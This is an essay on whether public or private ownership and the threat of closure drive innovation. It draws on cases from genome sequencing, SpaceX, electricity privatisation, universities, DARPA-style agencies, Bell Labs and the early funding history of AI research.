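The race to sequence the human genome comes closer to a fair test, because a public project and a private firm did much the same work at the same time. Sequencing means working out the order of the chemical units that make up DNA. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and was due to finish by 2005. In 1998 a new firm, Celera, led by the scientist Craig Venter, announced that it would do the job in three years. The public project then brought its deadline forward to 2003. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there with an incomplete genome, and the public project finished in April 2003.

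The gap between Celera's two years or so and the public project's thirteen overstates how much faster Celera was, because Celera started nine years later, with better machines, and its draft combined its own data with data the public project had already released. But many observers thought Celera caused the public project to speed up. If so, a single competitor made a public body work faster even though nobody was threatening to close it.

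Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, measured what people did with the sequences. The public project's rule was to post each sequence on an open website within 24 hours. Celera let academics use its data for non-commercial research but charged drug companies a reported $5 million to $15 million a year and required them to negotiate a further licence for any product they wanted to sell. These restrictions came from contracts rather than patents, and they ended for each gene once the public project had also sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

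Williams compared 1,682 genes that Celera sequenced first with 2,851 that the public project sequenced in 2001:

| By 2009 | Celera's genes | Public project's genes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of scientific publications since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Share used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

The comparison would be biased if the public project had already taken the best genes. Part of that project did target genes of known medical value, such as the one that causes Huntington's disease, and scientists had published less about Celera's genes even before anyone sequenced them. Adjusting for those earlier publications shrank the gaps. Williams puts the remaining loss at 20 to 30 percent, although her adjusted estimates for publications are only 12 to 15 percent of the average.

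Her most convincing test compares Celera's genes with one another and leaves out the public project's. Of Celera's genes, 1,047 became free to use in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier publications did not predict which would be freed first. Researchers soon published about both groups at a similar rate, but the genes restricted for an extra year still lagged in the number with a known link to a trait. The results are consistent with each extra year of restriction setting research back by a year that nobody made up later.

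These losses are relative to a world in which Celera had sequenced the same genes and given the sequences away. Without Celera, those genes would have had no published sequence until the public project reached them, which perhaps would have happened later than it did. Williams did not try to judge whether Celera's entry was good for innovation overall. Some researchers may also have switched from Celera's genes to others, so gains on those other genes may have offset part of the loss.

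The study is therefore evidence about intellectual property rather than private ownership. Williams mentions that a government could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its data. The sequencing would still have been private in that case. A public laboratory could also have charged for access. Even the finding about intellectual property depends on the form of protection. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, Sampat and Williams (2019) compared successful and unsuccessful gene patent applications and found that, on average, the patents had no important effect on later innovation.

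Celera survived as a company after its sequencing work ended and went on to make medical products. It dropped a programme, as public bodies also do, so this is not an example of a firm exiting the market.

### NASA and SpaceX

In 2010 NASA's analysts estimated what it would have cost the agency to develop the Falcon 9, a rocket that the private company SpaceX had just built. They used a model based on past NASA and Air Force projects. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives both the original estimates and a revision that followed a visit to SpaceX. In millions of 2010 dollars, they were:

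| | NASA's usual approach | More commercial approach |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 3,977 | 1,659 |
| Revised estimate | 1,383 | 443 |

(The presentation's summary gives 1,695 instead of 1,659, but the parts add up to 1,659, so someone probably swapped two digits.)

NASA usually uses a cost-plus contract, under which the government reimburses whatever the contractor spends and adds a fee. The revised commercial figure assumes a fixed price, so the company bears any overrun. The estimate for the usual approach fell by almost two-thirds because the analysts had started with wrong information. For example, they had assigned some weights to the wrong parts of the rocket and had not realised how much SpaceX was reusing from the earlier Falcon 1.

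The revised figures make the commercial approach look as if it costs a third as much, but about half of the gap comes from three items that the fixed-price estimate leaves out: the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for unexpected costs. These add $483 million to the cost-plus estimate, which would otherwise be $900 million, about twice the fixed-price estimate. The remaining difference comes largely from the analysts' assumptions. They assumed stable requirements, an efficient team, lean management and no government oversight for the fixed-price case, and the opposite for the cost-plus case. The two estimates therefore show what NASA's analysts believed about commercial development, and would have differed even if those beliefs were wrong.

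SpaceX's actual spending is better evidence. The company put the cost at about $300 million for the Falcon 9 and another $90 million for the Falcon 1, and NASA verified the figures. NASA analyst Edgar Zapata, in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, concluded that this was four to perhaps ten times cheaper than traditional contracting. The top of that range uses the original estimate of $3,977 million. Against the revised estimate, SpaceX's total of $390 million is about three and a half times cheaper. These comparisons are still with a hypothetical rocket, since NASA never tried to build a Falcon 9.

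SpaceX attributed its low costs to a small workforce, few layers of management, heavy use of its buildings and equipment, and doing most of the work itself. It estimated that a dollar of subcontracted work ended up costing $3 to $5, because each company in the chain added its overheads and profit. A young company can organise itself like this more easily than one with decades of suppliers and procedures, which fits the research on how organisations change with age.

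However, SpaceX developed its rocket partly with NASA's money and knowledge, so the comparison is between two ways for a public agency to buy a rocket. By Zapata's figures, developing the Falcon 9 and its Dragon cargo capsule cost $1,020 million in 2017 dollars, of which NASA paid $475 million, or 47 percent. NASA also shared decades of engineering knowledge, and the Dragon's heat shield is a version of a material that NASA had developed.

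#### Cargo to the space station

The Space Shuttle, which NASA owned, and the new commercial capsules both carried supplies to the International Space Station, so their running costs can be compared. Zapata calculated the cost of each delivery method in 2017 dollars. SpaceX charged about $89,000 per kilogram delivered and the other supplier, Orbital ATK, about $135,000. The Shuttle would have cost about $272,000 per kilogram if it had flown twice a year to deliver the same amount.

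The result depends heavily on the number of flights, because most of the Shuttle's costs, such as staff and buildings, were fixed. At five flights a year, the cost per kilogram falls to $96,000, well below Orbital ATK's and only slightly above SpaceX's. But five flights would have delivered about 69,000 kilograms in one year, whereas the two commercial contracts together called for 40,000 kilograms over several years. The Shuttle was therefore cheap only for a customer that needed far more cargo than NASA did. Comparing cargo alone is also somewhat unfair to the Shuttle, because it carried astronauts too.

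Cost is only one measure of innovation. NASA and SpaceX both did something new, though SpaceX did better at making it affordable. The Shuttle, a largely reusable spacecraft that first flew in 1981, was a major invention but never became cheap to fly. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in 2015 and reused one in 2017, so its savings on development came before its best-known innovation.

#### Ownership or the contract?

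Private companies also build NASA's most expensive rocket, the Space Launch System, which is designed to carry astronauts towards the Moon. Boeing and other contractors work mostly under cost-plus contracts. The Space Review puts the cost of each vehicle at $2.5 billion, not counting the capsule or ground systems, and attributes this to the contracts, since a contractor that gets back every dollar it spends has little reason to spend less. The rocket is much larger than a Falcon 9, so the two prices are not directly comparable. Still, private ownership does not keep costs down when the government covers every overrun.

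A fixed price does not guarantee low costs either. The Commercial Space Federation (2026), an industry body, complains that some agencies sign fixed-price contracts and then manage them as if they were cost-plus. Its members would benefit from less supervision, but the complaint is consistent with SpaceX's account of where the savings came from. If an agency keeps changing its requirements and asking for reports, the company still needs staff to handle them.

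Evidence on the effect of competition is mixed. Sousa (2025) describes how the cost of US military launches fell after 2013. The Defense Department had adopted a strategy in 2011 that combined steady production, long-term commitments and some opportunities for competition, but its first competitive fixed-price contract in over a decade went to SpaceX only in 2016. Some of the savings therefore came before a rival had won a contract, though the existing supplier may have expected one to.

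The prices NASA pays for launch services rose by an average of 2.82 percent a year after inflation from 1996 to 2024, enough to more than double them, according to a report described in *Reusable rockets are here so why is NASA paying more*. The trend did not change after SpaceX began supplying these launches in 2016. SpaceX's list price for a Falcon 9 has risen from $62 million to $70 million, though it is still below its competitors' prices. Government customers also pay extra for priority and for their own engineers' checks. A likely explanation is that SpaceX made launches much cheaper to provide but kept much of the saving because no competitor could match it. Schumpeter thought innovators needed this kind of temporary market power, but it means buyers can't assume that an innovation will lower what they pay.

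#### The part played by exit

Bankruptcy could easily have eliminated SpaceX before it changed the industry. Its first three Falcon 1 launches failed, and according to its founder, Elon Musk, the company had almost run out of money in 2008. The fourth launch succeeded that September, and in December NASA awarded SpaceX a large contract to carry cargo. Schumpeter had warned that a single crisis can kill a useful firm, and SpaceX survived partly because a government agency needed its services.

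NASA could also drop suppliers. It spent $39 million, in 2017 dollars, on Rocketplane Kistler, a third company in the cargo programme, which never got past the early stages, and NASA carried on with others. A public buyer with several suppliers can therefore select among them to some extent without itself closing.

A public agency can also end its own failing projects, though often late. NASA had planned a more powerful upper stage for the Space Launch System, to fly from the fourth mission onwards. NASA (2026) cited rising costs and delays to that stage when explaining why it wanted to buy a replacement without open competition. NASA was correcting a mistake, something Friedman thought governments had no mechanism for doing. But its explanation does not suggest that the correction was quick or cheap, and a company spending its own money might have given up sooner.

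### Electricity companies before and after privatisation

When a government sells a company, researchers can compare how it does much the same work under public and private ownership. Electricity is a well-studied case. A 2008 review of several countries by the economists Tooraj Jamasb and Michael Pollitt found that research spending dropped considerably after governments opened their electricity industries to competition. Britain, which began privatising its industry in 1990, was among the clearest examples.

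In a 2011 study, Jamasb and Pollitt found that British patents in renewable and other non-nuclear electricity technologies increased after the reforms, even though research spending had fallen. They thought the remaining research had become more productive. But some of these patents may have drawn on research that the old state company had paid for. If so, the benefits of cutting research would appear at once and the harm only years later, which is why they worried about the long run.

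Governments usually made several changes at once, so it is hard to tell which one reduced research spending. They sold the companies, let customers choose between suppliers, and often split a national monopoly into smaller firms. The split alone could have reduced spending. Suppose a research project costs £10 million and would save £30 million across the whole country. A national company that keeps the savings would pay for it. If the government split that company into 12 equal regional ones, each would save only £2.5 million, so none would pay for the project alone. They could share the cost, but each would prefer to wait for the others to pay.

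In 2012 Alessandro Sterlacchini compared large electricity companies around the world. His results suggest that ownership mattered as well as competition, because companies that stayed state-owned tended to spend more on research. However, spending measures effort, and a state company may spend more on research because a minister wants it to, whether or not the research produces anything useful.

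Later events in Britain are more informative. The local networks that carry electricity to homes remained monopolies after privatisation, and a regulator capped their prices for about five years at a time. If a company's research lowered its costs, the regulator would lower the cap at the next review to pass the savings to customers. Companies therefore had little reason to do research that took ten years to pay off. In 2005 the regulator began to let them recover most of the cost of approved research from their customers, up to 0.5 percent of revenue, and it later added a larger fund. Research spending recovered, and Jamasb and Pollitt's 2015 article describes the episode as a collapse and recovery.

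The networks had private owners, no direct competitors and little risk of closing both before and after 2005. Changing who paid for research was enough to revive spending on it. This doesn't show whether results improved, but it is strong evidence that budget rules can matter more than the risk of closing.

### State-owned firms in competitive industries

Electricity networks are unusual because customers can't switch to another set of cables. Most state-owned manufacturers have competitors, and the evidence on them is more favourable to private ownership. In a 2017 study, Lily Fang, Josh Lerner and Chaopeng Wu measured innovation at Chinese companies before and after the government privatised them, and compared the change with that at other companies over the same years. This removes the effect of any fixed differences between the two groups. Innovation increased after privatisation, and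 it increased more in cities that protected intellectual property better.

One possible reason for the difference between cities is that a private owner gains from an invention only if rivals cannot copy it, while the manager of a state company may gain little either way. Protection seems to have encouraged owners in China to invent, whereas restrictions on Celera's genome data reduced what other people did with it. These findings are compatible, because a right that rewards one inventor can also hinder others who want to build on the invention.

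The main weakness is that officials decided which companies to sell and when. They may have chosen those with the best prospects, whose innovation would have increased anyway. Chinese governments have also subsidised patents, which makes patents a less reliable sign of useful inventions. These companies changed owners without closing, so their improvement was adaptation rather than selection. Managers may have become more inventive because they feared that new owners would be readier to let the company fail, but a comparison of ownership cannot separate that effect from the prospect of larger profits.

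| Case | Which side did better | Measure | Does exit explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist and capitalist economies | Capitalist economies | New civilian products and speed of bringing inventions into use | Perhaps partly, but competition, prices and budget rules also differed |
| Human genome | Public project | Later research and diagnostic tests per gene | No, Celera's restrictions on its data do |
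| Falcon 9 | SpaceX, with NASA's money and knowledge | Development cost | Mostly no, the contract and a lean organisation explain more |
| Electricity companies | State-owned companies | Research spending | No, break-up and budget rules are likelier causes |
| British electricity industry | The industry after privatisation | Patents in non-nuclear technologies | Unclear, since several reforms came together |
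| Chinese companies | Privatised companies | Innovation after the sale | Not directly, since the companies survived |

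## How do some research institutions stay inventive without the threat of closure?

Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, once counted about 85 institutions in the Western world that existed by 1520 and were still doing much the same work, 70 of them universities. Some of these universities, such as Oxford and Heidelberg, still produce a great deal of original research. If organisations decayed with age and only closure repaired the damage, we would expect them to be among the least inventive institutions.

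Old universities do decay. Adam Smith, who studied at Oxford in the 1740s, wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that most of its professors had long since stopped even pretending to teach. He blamed their pay, which did not depend on having students. Oxford recovered in the nineteenth century after Parliament forced it to reform. An old institution can therefore recover without being closed.

### Universities that compete for people and money

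In *Scientific Productivity and Academic Organization in Nineteenth Century Medicine* (1960), the sociologist Joseph Ben-David tried to explain why the lead in medical research moved between countries from 1800 to about 1925. France made the most medical discoveries until about 1830. Germany then led in every decade until 1910, when the United States overtook it. His explanation was that the German and American systems were decentralised, so their universities competed with one another, while the French and British systems were not competitive.

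Germany was divided into many states for most of this period, and many of them had their own university. A professor who was unhappy in one state could move to another, so a government that wanted to keep him might have to give him a laboratory or a separate chair for his subject. Professors of anatomy, for example, had usually taught physiology as a sideline. Once some universities gave physiology its own chair, the others risked losing the best physiologists unless they did the same. Ben-David notes that competition forced universities into decisions that experts at the time considered premature or unnecessary. A single ministry following expert advice would probably not have made those decisions.

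This competition looks a lot like a market, except that universities that fell behind stayed open. They lost professors and students, and could win them back by copying their rivals.

Four countries and one field of science are a small sample, and these countries also differed in wealth and population. Competition did not keep Germany ahead. Ben-David's student Awraham Zloczower found that German discoveries in physiology slowed once every university had filled its chair in the subject. The professors were often young and could stay for decades, so ambitious students had to find another subject. American universities had more room for them because a department could have several professors in the same field.

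Better evidence comes from recent decades. Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues compared universities in Europe and the United States in *The Governance and Performance of Research Universities* (NBER, 2009). They measured research partly by the Shanghai ranking, which is based on factors such as publications and alumni with Nobel Prizes. Universities did better where they had more autonomy and faced more competition, both among European countries and among American public universities.

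Aghion and colleagues found that extra money produced more patents in American states where public universities had more autonomy and faced more competition from private ones. Because governments may simply give more autonomy to universities that are already good, they studied money that reached universities for political reasons unrelated to their research. This money also produced more patents in periods when competitions for federal grants were most prominent. Money also matters. In a policy brief, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2007) put average spending per student at under €10,000 in the European Union and over €35,000 in the United States, so governance can explain only part of the gap between European and American universities.

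Competition for grants can bring some of the benefit of closure because it changes how large each university is. Suppose three universities each do a third of a country's research, with quality of 10, 6 and 2, like the firms in the three-firm industry. The average quality is 6. If grant committees move money towards the better universities until their shares are a half, a third and a sixth, the average rises to 7.33. Closing the worst university and splitting its money equally between the other two would raise the average to 8. In this example, competition for grants achieves two-thirds of the gain from closure, and the weakest university still has a chance to improve.

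The gain depends on whether the committees can recognise good research. They have to judge experiments that nobody has done yet, whereas a baker's customers know whether they like the bread. Dewatripont, Sapir and colleagues (2010), in *The governance and performance of universities*, recommend more competitive grants and more autonomy for European universities, but much depends on how those grants work.

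### Grants that tolerate failure

Suppose a biologist can choose between a safe project, with an 80 percent chance of a publishable result within three years, and a bold one, with a 20 percent chance within three years and a 60 percent chance within eight. If her funder reviews grants every three years and renews only those with results, the bold project gives her an 80 percent chance of losing her laboratory. She will choose the safe one, even if the bold one would be worth ten times as much to medicine.

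In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two American funders that treated failure differently. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, typically funded a particular project for three to five years, and scientists without results found it hard to get their funding renewed. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funded people instead of projects. It appointed them for five years, was fairly lenient at the first review, and gave those it dropped two more years of reduced funding while they looked for support elsewhere.

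The economists compared 73 of the institute's scientists with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, giving more weight to those who most resembled the institute's choices. After their appointment, the institute's scientists published about 39 percent more papers than would be expected from the comparison group, and nearly twice as many papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

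The institute is good at spotting talent, and it may have chosen people who were about to do their best work anyway. Its scientists also got more money and prestige. But the increase in flops is hard to explain by talent or money alone, since both should make them rarer.

These results cast some doubt on the idea that organisations need the fear of failure to stay inventive, since less fear seems to have helped these scientists. But the institute did eventually stop funding some of them, and in Manso's theory a funder should combine tolerance of early failure with large rewards for later success. A permanent grant would offer no such reward, and might recreate the problem Smith complained about at Oxford.

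### DARPA and its copies

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, or DARPA, limits how long people stay and projects run. The US government set it up in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and its projects have contributed to the internet and stealth aircraft. It has no laboratories of its own. About a hundred programme managers, usually on terms of three to five years, choose technical problems, pay companies and universities to work on them, and stop projects that go badly.

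Fixed terms remove some of the causes of organisational decay. A manager who will leave in four years gains little from building up a department or winning allies for the next promotion. When she leaves, her pet projects lose their defender, and her successor brings new projects. The agency can therefore abandon most of what it does every few years without closing. Staff turnover and the ending of projects serve the same purpose as the exit of firms from a market.

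DARPA's famous successes do not prove that this arrangement works. Any agency that spent billions of dollars on thousands of projects would have some successes, and nobody knows what another agency would have done with the same money. Agencies modeled on DARPA provide a better test, because researchers can compare the applicants these agencies fund with the ones they reject.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) opened in 2009 to do for energy what DARPA does for defence. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) follows 25 start-ups that the agency funded in 2010 and compares them with other clean-energy start-ups of the same period. The comparison group included applicants that ARPA-E had rejected but encouraged, which suggests they came close to winning funding.

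The funded start-ups later patented at about twice the rate of similar companies, even after adjusting for their earlier patents and investment. The rejected applicants patented no more than other start-ups, so the difference does not come from inventive companies being more likely to apply. Start-ups with grants from an older energy office that plans its spending around existing technologies also patented no more than others, which suggests that money alone was not enough.

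ARPA-E's staff may still have picked companies that were about to patent a lot anyway. They have unusual freedom in choosing projects, because a programme director can overrule the outside reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney found that this freedom let the agency fund more uncertain and creative ideas without a significant loss in short-term project performance. A conventional committee would presumably have rejected some of those ideas.

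The start-ups were not significantly more likely than similar companies to survive, attract a buyer or list on the stock market, and they did not raise significantly more venture capital. But with only 25 companies, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Its estimate for venture capital is compatible with anything from 30 percent less than similar companies raised to five times as much.

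ARPA-E's inventions probably had trouble in the market partly because the agency has no customer of its own. The armed forces can buy what DARPA's contractors invent, at a high price if necessary, whereas a new battery has to compete with cheap existing ones from the start. In a 2019 essay on the DARPA model, Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney argued that the model suits only some research, mainly on young technologies that serve a clear mission and that existing funders neglect.

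The Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026) reports that by March 2026, ARPA-E's projects had led to 173 companies and 1,240 patents. It also reports that mergers, acquisitions and stock market listings of 36 ARPA-E ventures had been worth over $22 billion. These totals add little to the study of the 25 start-ups, because they include no comparison group and the association's members receive some of ARPA-E's money.

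Governments have copied DARPA without waiting for stronger evidence. In 2021 Eric Lander, President Biden's science adviser, proposed a health version, ARPA-H, with limited terms for staff and the freedom to start and stop projects at short notice. The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors* reported the plan, and Congress funded the agency the following year. ARPA-H is still too new to judge by the number of drugs it has produced.

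### What public research returns

The NIH also hardly ever closes anything, and it paid for 28 percent of American medical research in 2008. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) measured how much drug and biotechnology companies benefit from this funding. The benefit is hard to measure because the NIH may give more money to fields that are already promising, where companies would have patented more anyway.

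They got around this by using the luck in NIH funding. The NIH ranks applications by score and funds them in order until the money runs out, so applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good. Suppose six applications on cell signalling in cancer fall close to the line. On average, three should be funded. If five are, and each grant is worth $1.6 million, the field gets a windfall of $3.2 million.

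An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more private patents in the field, or roughly one for every two or three grants. The margin of error is wide, but a simpler method that uses all differences in funding gives between 3.2 and 3.7. These figures count all related patents, including those that do not cite NIH research. If public money had only paid for work that companies would otherwise have done, the total would not have risen. About half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. A company that sells only heart drugs would have had little reason to pay for research that led to patents for other diseases.

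Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that one successful programme may not be typical of government research. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, therefore looked at the whole American economy. They went through every significant change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five large federal agencies, kept those that did not seem to be a response to economic conditions, and tracked business productivity over the 15 years after each change.

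More money for civilian research raised productivity, but only after 8 years or more. To express this as a return, they use

ρ = φ × Y/K,

where K is the accumulated stock of government research, Y is the size of the economy, and φ is the percentage by which productivity rises when K rises by 1 percent. Their estimate of φ is about 0.11 and K is about 6 percent of Y, so ρ is about 0.11/0.06, or 180 percent. A direct estimate gives 171 percent, which means that each extra dollar of research capital adds $1.71 to the economy every year until it becomes obsolete. In the December 2025 version, the plausible estimates run from 140 to 210 percent. An earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* had given 150 to 300 percent.

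A dollar spent returns 1.71/(0.07 + 0.16), or about $7.43, after discounting future income at 7 percent a year and allowing for knowledge becoming outdated at about 16 percent a year. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the war to civilian government research.

The result depends heavily on the years of the space race, and without them the estimates become much less certain. For defence research, which includes DARPA, the effect on productivity could be positive or negative. DARPA accounts for only a small part of that spending, so this is weak evidence about DARPA itself. Secrecy may also keep military inventions out of civilian use for longer than 15 years.

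Estimates of the return on private research are lower, at around 55 percent, but these figures do not show that governments are three times as good at research as companies.

Companies, universities and research centres run by contractors did most of the government-funded work, so the return is on public funding rather than on public laboratories. The government spent 34 cents of every dollar on basic research, while private funders spent 6. Basic research tends to benefit people other than its funders, so it has little appeal to companies even though its return to society is high.

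The measured benefit also appears in business productivity. Soviet institutes did plenty of research, but much of it was wasted because factories had no reason to use it. Without companies that want new ideas, the American return might have been far lower. A high return on the next dollar spent on something shows that there is too little of it, not that it should replace everything else. A bakery with six ovens and one sack of flour will gain more from another sack than from a seventh oven, but it still needs ovens.

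### A private laboratory with a monopoly behind it

Private companies can also shelter researchers from competition. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, opened in 1925 and invented the transistor and the modern solar cell. AT&T had a monopoly on most telephone service, and regulators let it recover research costs through call charges. Bell Labs scientists could spend years on a problem in physics without worrying that a rival would put the company out of business.

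The same monopoly limited what others could do with the inventions. In 1949 the government sued AT&T, alleging that it had shut other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. The 1956 settlement required the company to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared later inventions that built on these patents with those that built on similar patents from other companies. Inventions based on the licensed patents increased by 17 percent, mainly because of young and small companies.

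In the published version of their paper, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) report that the increase lasted but occurred only outside telecommunications. AT&T still made its own equipment and owned most of the telephone companies that might have bought from a competitor, so a new company with the right to build a better telephone exchange had almost no one to sell it to.

Bell Labs partly supports both sides. A monopoly paid for some of the most important inventions of the twentieth century, which is close to what Schumpeter expected of large firms. But getting full use out of them took a court settlement and many small entrants.

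The shelter was also temporary. The government broke up AT&T in 1984, and the laboratory's owners began to face real competition. AT&T handed most of the laboratory to a new equipment company, Lucent, in 1996. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and the combined company gave up basic physics research in 2008. Nokia now owns what is left. The laboratory never closed, but it lost much of what had made it unusual once it had to justify its cost.

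### Who can withdraw the money?

Defenders of the market argument can reply that all these arrangements depend on somebody's goodwill. A funder can become cautious or lose interest. The NIH shows some signs of caution. In 1980 scientists were on average about 36 when they won their first major NIH grant, and by the 2010s they were over 40. Longer training explains part of this, but committees that want a record of results will also tend to favour people who have had time to build one.

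Politicians can also withdraw money for reasons unrelated to the quality of research. Around 2020, the White House budget office proposed ending ARPA-E's funding because the private sector was "better positioned to finance disruptive energy research" (quoted in Goldstein et al.). Congress kept the agency going.

The second Trump administration went much further. In early 2025 it cancelled hundreds of NIH grants, many because of their subject. It dismissed the first director of ARPA-H, Renee Wegrzyn, before her term was over. In April it froze more than $2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university refused demands about its hiring, admissions and governance. A federal judge ruled in September that the freeze was unlawful. For 2026 the administration proposed cutting the NIH's budget by about 40 percent and that of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's other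 basic research, by more than half. Congress rejected most of these cuts in early 2026.

In September 2025 Azoulay, Clancy and two co-authors estimated in *Science* what might have been lost if a cut of that size had come decades earlier. They used old review scores to identify the NIH grants that would not have been funded if the budget had been 40 percent smaller. More than half of the recent drugs they examined had patents that cited research from at least one of those grants. A citation doesn't prove that the drug depended on the research, and other funders would have paid for some of the work. Because the losses would have taken decades to appear, the politicians who made the cut would have had little chance to learn from them.

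Private funding is no more secure. Bell Labs lost the protection of AT&T's monopoly through a lawsuit, and a company can close its research department in a bad year. American universities are especially exposed because so much of their research money comes from one source. The federal government paid for about 55 percent of their research in 2023.

The German universities that Ben-David studied were under many different governments, so a professor dismissed by one could find a post under another. In 1837 the King of Hanover dismissed seven professors at Göttingen, including the physicist Wilhelm Weber and the brothers Grimm, for protesting when he set aside the constitution. Within a few years Weber had a chair in Leipzig and the Grimms were in Berlin. American scientists have fewer such options at home, but other governments are trying to recruit them. In May 2025 the European Union announced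 €500 million over three years to attract researchers from abroad.

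## What part did public money and company failure play in the history of AI?

Governments and companies have each given up on AI more than once since the 1950s. We can get some sense of whether these failures renewed the field or only set it back by following the people who left and the ideas they took with them.

### Defence money and the British cuts

AI began with private money. In 1955 Claude Shannon of Bell Labs, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and two young mathematicians, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, proposed a summer workshop on AI at Dartmouth College, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 towards it. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American support for computing, recounts that IBM's interest soon cooled. Around 1960 an internal IBM report argued strongly against broad support for AI. By then the Air Force and the Navy were paying for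 much of the research. This was normal, since military agencies supplied about 80 percent of federal research money in the 1950s, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

Starting in 1962, DARPA, then called ARPA, turned a few small AI projects into a large field. A computing project at MIT, for instance, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. DARPA's money built up laboratories at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon, and their students took AI to other universities and into companies. A company could not expect to earn much from problems that might take thirty years to solve, which may be why IBM left most of them to the government.

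DARPA became less patient. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. DARPA's spending on AI at the main universities hardly fell, but its managers wanted more reports and more tangible results. In 1971 they began a five-year programme, at $3 million a year, to build a system that could understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. One system arguably met the target, but nobody had fully settled beforehand how to test the systems, and DARPA ended the programme without the follow-up it had planned.

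Two doctoral students from that programme, James and Janet Baker, had graduated in 1975 and joined IBM, one of the few places still working on the problem. They grew impatient because IBM seemed reluctant to develop a simpler product it could sell sooner. In 1979 they moved to a subsidiary of Exxon, which quit the speech business less than three years later. With few alternatives left, they founded their own company, Dragon Systems, in 1982. Government contracts helped it survive its early years, and in 1997 it released a dictation program that understood continuous speech. IBM released a competing program the following month.

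Public money had trained the Bakers, and two large companies' lack of interest had pushed them to start their own, Dragon. In 2000 they sold it to Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian company that went bankrupt within months after an accounting fraud. Another firm bought the software and kept selling it, so in this case an invention did pass to a new owner through bankruptcy.

The Science Research Council, the main sponsor of AI in Britain, had helped to set up a large department at Edinburgh. By 1973 the department's researchers had built a robot that could assemble objects from a heap of parts, but its leaders were quarrelling about what AI was for. The council asked the mathematician James Lighthill, who was not an expert in AI, to review the field. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, recounts that Lighthill approved of research on factory automation and on the brain but thought that attempts to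 build intelligent robots had achieved little. Funding for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the council had steered the supposedly independent report in advance, and that Lighthill spent 39 days on it.

Lighthill judged a whole field, so the cuts did little to favour good laboratories over bad ones. Even a good laboratory was vulnerable if it depended on a single funder. The psychologist Richard Gregory had been luckier, because he left Edinburgh in 1970 with money from a different funder, the Medical Research Council, and set up a laboratory in Bristol.

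In 1982 Lighthill argued that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh, because the university reorganised and sidelined the department's quarrelsome founder, Donald Michie. Lighthill was not a neutral judge, but the smaller department later produced a version of the programming language Prolog that strongly influenced researchers in Japan. In *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007), Howe, who ran the department for almost twenty years, describes the period after the report as a decade of lost confidence. The department had only four academic staff when substantial government funding returned in 1983, and it soon grew to 15.

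The report also unsettled researchers who later became influential. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the department's leaders, sided with Lighthill and moved to Sussex in 1974, where he developed methods that computers still use to recognise images. His doctoral student Geoffrey Hinton was working on neural networks, which Longuet-Higgins had come to think were a mistake.

### Two government programmes that missed their goals

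In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project. The ministry wanted computers that could reason with stored knowledge, using programs written in logic and many processors working at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. They built five models of computer, including one with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

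By the time the engineers finished, the computer industry had gone in a different direction. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a June 1992 *New York Times* article reporting that the project had missed many of its goals and that Japanese computer companies did not want its technology. The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Japan's willingness to stick to a long-term plan, usually a strength, had kept the engineers on a path that seemed sensible in 1982 but no longer did.

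Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) reply in *Japan's technology policy* that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the whole world, and that commercial results were never the goal. Giving the software away fits that goal, but it benefits other countries only if they want the software.

Odagiri et al. (1997), in *Research consortia as a vehicle for basic research*, conclude that the project's most important contribution was spreading the knowledge it created. Japanese researchers rarely changed employers, so a temporary institute staffed by people on loan from different companies gave them an unusual chance to work together. But Odagiri et al. doubt that the project is a model for later ones.

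The project also frightened other governments into spending more, including Britain, which put new money into AI in 1983. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thinks the project's main effect abroad was on how governments organised research, since European companies and universities had previously had little contact. Competition with Japan therefore spurred public bodies to act, much as Celera later spurred the Human Genome Project, even though the Japanese were developing the wrong technology.

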